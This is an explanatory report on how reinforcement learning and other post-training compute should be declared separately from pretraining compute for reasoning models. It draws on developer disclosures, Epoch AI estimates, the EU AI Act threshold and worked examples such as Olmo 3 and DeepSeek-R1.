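# Reporting reinforcement learning and post-training compute separately for reasoning models

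## How a reasoning model is trained and what a compute declaration is for

A compute declaration is a developer's or state's formal statement of how much computation was used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Regulators ask for the figure because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and because a developer knows the figure before anyone can test the model.

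Reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, complicate compute declarations. They owe much of that ability to reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model makes attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the training software then changes the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. RL comes at the end of a sequence of training stages. Compute declarations developed around pretraining, the first and oldest stage.

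### The stages of training

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it continues a text. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each training stage uses different material to change these parameters.

Most developers publish little about their training stages. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published nearly everything about Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, so the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model is a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the data and the order of the stages. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the GPU-hours for each stage, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour.

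In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the prediction error. Olmo 3 32B was trained this way on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has only been trained to continue text and does not reliably follow instructions.

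Continued pretraining, or mid-training, applies the same process as pretraining to a smaller, more selective body of text with a lot of mathematics and code. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), its purpose is less to add knowledge than to prepare the model for RL, and it typically takes 100 to 500 billion tokens. The Olmo team did two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens and merged the resulting weights, then trained on long documents so that the model could handle long inputs. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives a larger figure for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 models, at 1 trillion of their 9 trillion training tokens. Because the arithmetic is identical to pretraining, the boundary between the two stages depends largely on how the developer chooses to label them.

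Post-training covers everything after that. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good responses to prompts. For Olmo 3, these were mostly synthetic examples with long reasoning written out. Olmo 3 then went through a short round of preference tuning on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally RL. RL requires prompts and a way to score the answers, and it trains the model on text the model has just written.

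| Stage (Olmo 3 32B, reasoning version) | What goes in | What comes out | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of general text | Base model | 1,050,287 |
| Mid-training | Two runs of 100 billion selected tokens | Base model stronger in maths and code | 29,058 |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, including long documents | Base model that accepts long inputs | 23,497 |
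| Supervised fine-tuning | Two runs of about 22 billion tokens of worked examples | Model that writes out its reasoning | 18,070 |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse responses | Model primed for RL | 661 |
| RL | Prompts, scores and the model's own attempts | Reasoning model | 95,900 |

Pretraining accounts for 86% of these GPU-hours and RL for 8%. These figures cover only the final training runs of one fairly small model. Some developers now use at least as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

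The order of training stages is not fixed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as evidence that reinforcement learning can produce long reasoning from a base model without supervised reasoning examples. A declaration form therefore can't assume that every model went through every stage.

### One step of reinforcement learning

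RL is a loop, and the chips that run it are usually split into two groups. Generators run the current model to produce attempts, and trainers update its parameters. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used this arrangement with 16 attempts per problem in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

Suppose the prompt is a competition maths problem with a known answer. The generators run the model on it 16 times. Each complete attempt, a chain of reasoning followed by a solution, is called a rollout. The rollouts differ because the model picks each token with some randomness. Rollouts can be long. Khatri and colleagues allowed up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning in most of their experiments, and the Olmo 3 reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens per rollout.

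A verifier, here a simple program, compares each final answer with the known one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Say 4 of the 16 are correct. The group's mean score is 4/16 = 0.25, and each rollout's advantage is its own score minus that mean:

- a correct rollout has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75;
- an incorrect rollout has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

The advantages sum to zero across the group (4 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 = 0), so the step rewards rollouts that score above the model's current average on this problem. Correct rollouts carry little weight on a problem the model nearly always solves. If 15 of the 16 rollouts had been correct, each correct one would have had an advantage of only 0.0625, and the single failure would have had an advantage of −0.9375.

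The trainers now adjust the parameters to make the tokens in the four correct rollouts more probable and those in the other twelve less probable, in proportion to the advantage. Wang and colleagues show that pretraining and fine-tuning fit the same equation, except that every token in those stages gets a weight of 1 regardless of quality, while in RL the weight depends on the rollout's score. The basic version of RL is a bit crude because it gives every token in a correct rollout the same credit, including tokens in mistaken steps.

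In practice, many recipes divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation. In this example the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages become roughly 1.73 and −0.58. Khatri and colleagues compared three ways of handling this scaling and found that they performed similarly. Most recipes also cap the influence of any token whose probability has shifted a lot since the generators produced it.

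Finally, the trainers send the new weights to the generators, and the next step begins. In the version that Khatri and colleagues preferred, the generators receive new weights partway through a rollout and continue without stopping, which leaves fewer chips idle. A standard step in their experiments used 768 rollouts across 48 problems, and their longest run on an 8-billion-parameter model lasted 7,400 steps.

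If all 16 rollouts succeed, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update, but generating the rollouts still uses compute. Scoring can also take a lot of compute. Where no program can check an answer, as with the tone of a reply, developers use a reward model, typically a second language model trained on human preferences, which has to process every rollout.

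Generation is also where most of the chip time goes. For the Olmo 3 32B reasoning model, Morrison and colleagues recorded 68,500 GPU-hours on the generators against 27,400 on the trainers, and the trainers sat idle about three quarters of the time waiting for rollouts. (A GPU-hour is a measure of time, then, and a poor guide to how many operations a chip performed.)

### Counting pretraining, and what the count predicts

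Pretraining is much easier to count. The standard rule is

pretraining FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on Olmo 3's predecessor, credits the rule to Kaplan and colleagues, who published it in 2020. The six has a simple origin. To predict a token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about 4 more. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for any given token, N is that fraction, the active parameters.

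For Olmo 3 32B, the rule gives 6 × 32 billion parameters × 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, it gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule is approximate and leaves out some of the computation for long inputs, but it needs only the parameter and token counts, which developers often publish. Estimating RL compute takes a longer calculation because RL mixes generating text with learning from it.

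What makes the pretraining count useful is the scaling law, a formula fitted to a series of training runs that predicts the result of a larger one. In its simplest form,

L(C) = E + k × C^(−α)

Here C is pretraining compute and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and k and α are fitted constants. Every tenfold increase in compute shrinks the removable part of the loss by the same proportion, which would be about 11% if α were 0.05. The returns diminish predictably enough for a developer to forecast the loss of a very large run from small ones.

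Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, report a strong relationship between pretraining compute and loss, but a weaker one between compute and benchmark scores averaged over many tasks. They don't consider compute a reliable predictor of performance on any individual task. The relationship between compute and capability also changes over time, as better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. So even before reasoning models, a reader could infer a model's general level of capability from a compute declaration, but not much about whether it could do a particular dangerous task.

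### Who reads a declaration

Regulators are the clearest existing readers of compute declarations. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, address systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells providers of general-purpose models to estimate their training compute so that they know whether they meet the threshold. The Act also gives the Commission powers to demand information, evaluate models itself and, from 2 August 2026, impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

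For this reader, the declaration can pick out early the few models that deserve a closer look. Erben and colleagues recommend a first notification when the developer decides how much compute to allocate, typically three or four weeks before training starts, when there is nothing to test yet. They also value compute as a measure because outsiders, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, could check it without seeing the model's design.

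Another possible reader is a state that receives declarations from other states under an international agreement on AI. A regulator who doubts a declaration can order an evaluation, but this state may have no access to the model and no legal power to obtain it. Its inspectors would then have to use the declaration, and whatever checks the agreement allows, to judge how capable the model is likely to be and whether it breaches a limit. Errors in the declaration matter more in this case because the inspectors can't correct them by running the model.

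Pretraining was the natural thing to ask about because it used to be nearly all of the compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1% of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ used for pretraining. Leaving fine-tuning out made no practical difference to whether a model crossed a compute threshold. Pretraining was also a single large run that the developer had to plan and pay for in advance, using a simple formula to calculate its compute and a scaling law to predict its result. Recital 111 of the AI Act is broader and counts pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning towards a cumulative total. But that total does not show how much of the compute went to pretraining and how much to RL.

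### The change that began with o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more RL compute and with more time spent thinking about each question. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-4o.

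Developers had already used RL for years to make models more helpful and less offensive, with scores based on human preferences. Now they could also use it to increase capability by adding training compute, as they did with pretraining, but under constraints that OpenAI described as substantially different. The AIME comparison can't show how much the extra training and the extra thinking time each contributed, because o1 had both and OpenAI published no FLOP figure for either.

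The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, while earlier ones came largely from bigger models and more pretraining. But Erben and colleagues found that, of the companies that had released reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

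## How much compute developers spend on RL

Some developers now report spending more compute on RL and other post-training than on pretraining, while others spend only a few percent of their pretraining compute on it. A single total doesn't distinguish between these cases, so declarations need to list RL compute separately. It is much harder to establish exactly how much compute the biggest companies spend on RL, because they mostly describe it relative to something else, such as an earlier model.

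### What developers have disclosed

Most public information comes from a few sentences in developers' own publications: OpenAI (2025) on o3, the successor to o1; xAI's *Grok 4* (2025); DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025); and Cursor's pages about its coding models, *Introducing Composer 1.5* and *Composer*. Smaller developers have published actual GPU-hours in *EngGPT2* (2026), *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026).

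| Date | Model | What the developer said | Unit | Compared with | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | "An additional order of magnitude" in training compute | None given | Earlier RL, apparently o1's | Absolute amount; ratio to pretraining |
| July 2025 | xAI's Grok 4 | RL "at pretraining scale"; over ten times more compute than before | None given | Unspecified earlier training | Absolute amount; which stages the tenfold rise covers |
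| December 2025 | *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Post-training budget above 10% of pretraining | "Cost" | Pretraining | RL as a separate figure; which runs the budget covers |
| Before March 2026 | Cursor's Composer 1.5 | RL scaled 20 times; post-training above the base model's pretraining | "Compute", no unit | Composer 1; the base model's pretraining | Absolute amounts; RL's share of post-training |
| March 2026 | *EngGPT2* | About 4,000 GPU-hours of post-training, or 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | GPU-hours and FLOP | About 235,000 GPU-hours of pretraining | RL as a separate figure |
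| May 2026 | Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 85% of compute on "additional training and RL" | "Compute", no unit | Total, including the base model | Split between RL and continued pretraining |
| September 2026 | *CantoneseLLM v2* | 1,697 GPU-hours of RL, or 2,472 with failed attempts | GPU-hours | 327 GPU-hours for the other stages its developers ran | The base model's pretraining |
| October 2026 | *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | 763 GPU-hours of RL | GPU-hours | About 25,147 GPU-hours for the main phase of continued pretraining | Tests, retries and discarded runs |

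None of the statements from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek or Cursor gives RL compute in FLOP.

OpenAI's tenfold rise almost certainly refers to RL compute and not to all training compute, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI developers' use of compute. At o3's launch, OpenAI showed a chart of scores on the AIME mathematics exam against training compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25%. A model with that little total training compute would probably have been hopeless at AIME. The argument is convincing, but it gives only the ratio between two unknown numbers. A tenfold rise could have taken RL from 0.1% of pretraining compute to 1%, or from 10% to 100%.

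People have attached the tenfold figure in xAI's Grok 4 announcement to several different quantities. xAI wrote that the training run used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously", without specifying what it had used previously. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, took this to mean ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* describes it as ten times as much processing power for training overall. R&D World reported that, at the launch, Elon Musk said Grok 4 had 100 times more training than Grok 2, and xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba said the company's cluster had enabled ten times more RL compute than any rival model.

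These can't all describe the same quantity. Suppose Grok 4's RL used as much compute as its pretraining, and its pretraining used as much as Grok 3's. If Grok 3 had little RL, total training compute would have roughly doubled from Grok 3 to Grok 4, while RL compute could easily have grown tenfold. Even "at pretraining scale" could mean either that RL used as many operations as pretraining or only that it used as many chips for as long, which would involve fewer operations because chips doing RL spend much of their time waiting.

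Cursor's statements are more useful because they compare post-training directly with pretraining. For Composer 1.5, the company scaled RL 20 times further than for Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model, and post-training ended up using more compute than the base model's pretraining. If nearly all of that post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL was already about 5% of pretraining compute or more, and Cursor went from there to over 100% in a few months.

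Composer 2.5 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor's 85% implies that it spent 85/15, or about 5.7 times, as much compute on the model as Moonshot had. But the 85% covers "additional training and RL", and the additional training appears to include continued pretraining. Composer 2, built on the same base, had continued pretraining on a large body of code before its RL, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes Composer 2.5 as following the same recipe, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* includes details of the software for continued pretraining.

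RL's share must therefore be below 85%, and Cursor has not given the split. RL's share would still exceed Moonshot's 15% unless the continued pretraining and any fine-tuning took more than 70% of the total. That seems unlikely for a model that Cursor promotes largely on its RL, but a declaration should give the split so that an inspector doesn't have to guess.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

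Ranking the figures for Olmo 3 (8%), DeepSeek-V3.2 (over 10%) and Composer 2.5 (85%) would mean very little, partly because they are in different units.

EngGPT2 is one of the few models whose developer published enough to compare post-training with pretraining in both GPU-hours and FLOP. Post-training took about 4,000 GPU-hours and pretraining 235,000, a ratio of 1.7%. But the chips ran at 21% of their peak speed in pretraining and well below 10% in post-training, where they spent much of the time generating text in small batches. Pretraining used about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP and post-training about 3.6 × 10²⁰, a ratio of 0.65%. Relative to pretraining, post-training is therefore more than two and a half times as large in GPU-hours as in FLOP.

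Cost figures have the same bias because developers pay for chips by the hour. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of peak speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in RL. Their appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1% to 10%, so even specialists are unsure what to assume. If DeepSeek's figure is a share of cost, and the company paid the same hourly price throughout, then under the 5% to 20% range, post-training that cost 10% as much as pretraining could have used 1.4% to 13% as many operations.

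The figures also cover different work. EngGPT2's post-training figure includes supervised fine-tuning, and Composer 2.5's 85% apparently includes continued pretraining. DeepSeek-V3.2's figure is the hardest to interpret. DeepSeek first used large-scale RL to train a specialist model for each of six domains, including mathematics, programming and agentic search. It then used the specialists' outputs to train the final model, which also had thousands of RL steps of its own. DeepSeek's sentence about the 10% budget is unclear on whether it includes the specialists. If each specialist used as much RL compute as the final model, including all six would multiply the RL figure by seven.

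It is also unclear what DeepSeek counts as pretraining. Before post-training, it continued pretraining the model on 943.7 billion tokens to adapt it to a more efficient way of handling long inputs. The post-training percentage would fall if this work were added to pretraining and rise if it were added to post-training.

The choice of denominator can matter more than any of this. Olmo 3's RL was 8% of all the GPU-hours in its final training runs, but 84% of the GPU-hours in post-training. For CantoneseLLM v2, RL was also 84% of the GPU-hours for the stages its developers ran themselves. Cursor's figure is almost the same, at 85%, but its total includes the pretraining of the base model, which the CantoneseLLM total leaves out. CantoneseLLM v2's developers used 1,697 GPU-hours for RL, less than a fiftieth of what the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3.

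A large base model can also make a substantial RL run look negligible. Nvidia built its reasoning model Llama-Nemotron Ultra from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretraining took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the RL took roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of that. It puts DeepSeek-R1's RL at about 20% of its base model's pretraining compute. DeepSeek-R1's percentage is around 50 times higher, but its RL run used only four times as much compute. The rest of the gap comes from the difference in pretraining compute.

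RL compute figures also depend on whether they include failed runs. CantoneseLLM's figure rises by 46% when it includes failed attempts, while the GPU-hours in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* cover only the work behind the released model, not discarded runs. CantoneseLLM's higher figure is therefore not directly comparable with those GPU-hours, even though both developers reported RL separately and in the same unit.

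### What outsiders can estimate

When developers publish less about a model, outsiders have to estimate its RL compute from other models. In May 2025, when Epoch AI tried to work out how much RL compute o1 and o3 had used, its best evidence was three other reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1 at about 20%, Llama-Nemotron Ultra at under 1%, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning at under 0.01%.

Epoch AI's estimate for Phi-4-reasoning shows how rough estimates of RL compute are. Microsoft reported 90 RL steps, each with 64 problems and 8 rollouts per problem. Epoch AI read an average length of about 10,000 tokens per rollout off the middle of a graph, for a total of 460 million tokens. It then applied the 6 × N × D rule for pretraining to the model's 14 billion parameters and got about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This figure could be wrong by a factor of several and the run would still be tiny.

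These three models don't narrow the range for o1 or o3 very much. Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra were both trained on reasoning examples generated by other models before RL, so they may have needed less RL than a frontier model. Epoch AI's other clue was a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He wrote that spending on RL was still small at every company, and that raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. It isn't clear whether he had a particular model in mind.

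RL compute was no easier to estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI, which specialises in such estimates, could only place it between 10% and 200% of pretraining compute. RL would then be between 9% and 67% of the two stages combined.

Uncertainty on this scale would matter to a regulator. If a model used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, RL at 10% of that amount would bring the total to 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, while RL at 200% would bring it to 1.5 × 10²⁵, above it. An outsider who knew the exact pretraining figure still couldn't tell whether the model had exceeded the threshold.

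### The 2025 forecast and what followed

In its May 2025 analysis, Epoch AI also forecast that RL compute would catch up with the largest training runs of any kind "perhaps within a year" if developers kept multiplying it by ten every few months, as OpenAI had from o1 to o3. Those runs then used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as overall training compute, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI said growth could stall earlier, for example if developers ran short of suitable problems to train on.

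Before reasoning models, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, still described laboratories' RL spending as generally small compared with pretraining.

xAI's announcement came only two months after the forecast. If "at pretraining scale" means a similar number of operations, Grok 4 had closed the gap already. Cursor then passed its base model's pretraining with Composer 1.5, also within the year. On the other hand, DeepSeek was only reporting something over 10% in December 2025, and it complained in the same document that developers of open models were investing too little in post-training. So the forecast was about right for the companies that pushed RL hardest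 and too fast for at least one other major developer.

Exceeding the base model's pretraining compute is also easier than matching the largest training runs anywhere, which was Epoch AI's threshold. Composer 2.5 probably didn't reach that threshold. Its base model has 32 billion active parameters. If the base accounted for 15% of the whole model's compute, Moonshot would have had to train it on about 78 trillion tokens for the total to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. That is five times as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3 405B. The other part of Epoch AI's forecast, the slowdown to fourfold growth, is harder to check because it would take absolute RL compute figures from the same developer at least a year apart.

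By early 2026, SemiAnalysis thought it had been right that the main gains were coming from more RL compute. Its *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributed 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models to post-training and RL alone, all with GPT-4o as the base model.

A more recent estimate, from SemiAnalysis, covers the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI. Lambert (2026) showed the chart in a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*. Post-training and RL rise from 5% of the total in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the last quarter of 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The later quarters are estimates. If they are roughly right, the ratio of pretraining compute to post-training and RL compute went from about 13 to 1 to about 1 to 8 in under three years.

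Lambert, a researcher who has worked on open post-training since 2023, gives several reasons why RL uses so much compute. One is that the tasks have become longer. On one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, the median rollout took 7 minutes for mathematics and science problems and 93 minutes for software engineering problems, which typically took 249 turns. Another reason is the heavy use of language models as graders.

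The chart is good evidence that RL has become a major use of compute at these companies, but it doesn't show that any one model had an 8-to-1 ratio. Company-wide figures include experiments and abandoned runs, which can use far more compute than the final training of released models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about 10% of it went to final training runs. A company can also reuse a base model. If it pretrains one model with 100 units of compute and builds five releases on it with 60 units of RL each, the company uses three times as much compute for RL as for pretraining, even though each release has had less RL than pretraining.

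## Why pretraining compute alone misjudges a reasoning model

When a developer builds several releases on one base model, they all have the same pretraining compute. A forecaster who knows only that figure has to predict the same scores for all of them, although the real scores can differ by a factor of two. When models have different bases, ranking them by pretraining compute can put the weaker one first. Adding RL compute to the pretraining figure helps less than one might expect, because an operation used for RL doesn't have the same effect as one used for pretraining.

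### Models that share a base

DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, come from the same pretrained base. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that V3 solved 39.2% of the AIME 2024 problems with one attempt at each, and R1 79.8%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, V3 scored 36.2% and R1 65.9%. The gap was smaller on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, where V3 scored 59.1% and R1 71.5%. Someone who predicted R1's scores from its pretraining compute, based on how chat models perform, would have underestimated it on all three tests, and by very different amounts.

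V3 also had some post-training, so this pair doesn't show the whole effect of RL. DeepSeek-R1-Zero comes closer, because DeepSeek applied RL directly to the base model without first training it on worked examples. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during RL. The RL used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

The cleanest comparison is between two versions of Olmo 3. The Allen Institute released Olmo 3 Think 32B after 750 RL steps, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Everything before RL was identical. Ettinger and colleagues give these scores:

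| Benchmark | What it tests | 750 RL steps | 2,300 RL steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| PopQA | Recall of facts | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Quality of chat replies | 74.2 | 69.1 |

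Tripling the RL raised the score on one test by 20 points but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 5, which is probably too large a drop to be noise. The GPQA score also fell, but that could be noise, since GPQA scores vary by about 1.5 points from run to run. Performance was still improving when the team stopped at 2,300 steps because it ran short of compute.

The same pretraining figure applies to Olmo 3 Instruct 32B, which gives short, direct answers. Morrison and colleagues found that the stages specific to the reasoning model used 17 times as much energy as those specific to the Instruct model.

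### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presented the model as the company's largest yet and credited its improvements to more unsupervised learning, which is essentially pretraining. GPT-4.5 answered without a long chain of reasoning. GPT-5 followed less than six months later and was clearly better. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, OpenAI reported 38.0% for GPT-4.5 and later 74.9% for GPT-5.

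Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI hasn't published a figure for either model. The estimate covers each model's entire final training run, including RL. Ranking the two models by pretraining compute or by total training compute therefore puts them in the wrong order of capability.

According to Epoch AI, reasoning techniques let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and still get the same performance. In its illustrative example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training might perform about as well as one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning post-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate that rests on limited data and depends on the benchmark.

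OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because post-training a bigger model takes more experiments, each of which costs more, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. If that's right, the low total for GPT-5 reflects a commercial deadline as much as a technical limit, and OpenAI's later models need not have similarly low totals.

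A forecaster can also make the opposite error. Someone who had estimated the value of pretraining compute from reasoning models would have expected far too much of GPT-4.5 in mathematics. In OpenAI's own comparison, it scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, against 87.3% for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. But GPT-4.5 led by 85.1% to 81.1% on a multilingual test of general knowledge, and by 32.6% to 10.8% on SWE-Lancer Diamond, a set of freelance programming jobs. Which model is more capable depends on the task, so no single compute figure could have predicted both o3-mini's lead in mathematics and GPT-4.5's lead on the other two tests.

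### Adding RL compute to the total

The obvious fix is to report the sum of pretraining and RL compute. Epoch AI uses an unweighted sum of pretraining and post-training compute for its own public estimates of training compute, but it has criticised policies that depend on such a sum in an article written with Google DeepMind staff.

The Epoch AI article's main example is o1-high, OpenAI's o1 set to reason at length. GPT-4o, its probable base, scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, while o1-high scored 77% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Epoch AI argues that the scores would barely have moved if OpenAI had spent that compute on more pretraining. The scaling law for pretraining supports this. With an exponent of 0.05, 10% more compute reduces the removable part of the loss by 1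 − 1.1^(−0.05), or about 0.5%. Total training compute would be the same whether OpenAI spent the extra compute on this training or on more pretraining.

The article also objects that the usual compute total omits teacher models, synthetic data and reward models. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, took about a quarter of its pretraining compute budget. Models can also gain capability without further training, as when Anthropic's Claude Code gives a model tools for working on software. Like Erben and colleagues, Epoch AI and its co-authors would still use compute to pick out models for scrutiny, but alongside evaluations and rules for particular applications or organisations. They also ask for research into better metrics.

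### Why an RL operation buys something different

RL gives a model far less information per token than pretraining does. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that a token supplies about 3 bits for most of pretraining, while a right-or-wrong verdict in RL supplies at most 1 bit for a whole rollout, which may be 10,000 tokens long or more. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but the pretraining figure is lower because a partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next.

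For a group of attempts at one problem, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) gives the limit as

information per problem ≤ k × H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here k is the number of rollouts and p is the chance that a rollout succeeds. If 4 of 16 rollouts succeed on a problem, H(0.25) is 0.81 bits, so the whole group supplies about 13 bits. If each rollout is 10,000 tokens, the model writes 160,000 tokens to get those bits. The same number of pretraining tokens would supply about 480,000 bits, or 37,000 times as much. For agents whose rollouts run to a million tokens, Ord puts the ratio on the order of a million.

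R1-Zero's scores show that this doesn't make an RL operation 37,000 times less valuable. The figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, and much of what it learns in pretraining is of little use, such as the exact wording of an online comment. The reward always concerns success at the task. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* adds that repeated sampling separates this signal from noise, because the features that lead to success repeatedly coincide with high rewards while irrelevant ones cancel out. Developers can also get more than one bit from a rollout by scoring partial success.

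A fixed disadvantage in information per operation wouldn't explain diminishing returns either. The amount per operation would have to fall during training, which happens if rollouts get longer, as R1-Zero's did. If their length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps.

RL also differs from pretraining in breadth. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody was testing, while RL covers tasks the developer chose, which tend to have checkable answers. Ord suspects that RL teaches narrow skills in depth, and he points to DeepMind's early game-playing agents, for which training on one Atari game usually got in the way of learning another. The Olmo 3 scores fit this fairly well, since they rose in mathematics, logic and instruction-following but not in factual recall.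 Chat quality fell even though the RL data included general chat, so including a domain in RL doesn't guarantee a gain in it.

The return on RL also depends on the base model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining small language models on human chess games, then training them with RL on chess puzzles. For a given model size and total compute budget, they stopped pretraining at different points and spent the rest on RL. With small budgets, it was best to spend nearly everything on pretraining, because extra RL couldn't make up for weak pretraining. The best share for RL grew with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% for their 20-million-parameter model. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical study, instead finds that RL's best share rises with the budget and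 then falls. Nobody has established which pattern holds for the largest models.

The results of post-training also depend on how skillfully the compute is used. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents each post-trained a language model, and the GPU-hours they used had almost no correlation with progress on benchmarks (−0.01) and a weak negative correlation with human ratings (−0.21). People preferred one agent's model, which took 19 GPU-hours, to two others that took about 1,000 each. Ten agents is a small sample, and frontier developers presumably waste less compute, but the result is a reason not to treat post-training compute as a measure of quality.

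Suppose a regulator receives declarations for two models:

| | Pretraining FLOP | RL FLOP | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.14 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Model B | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

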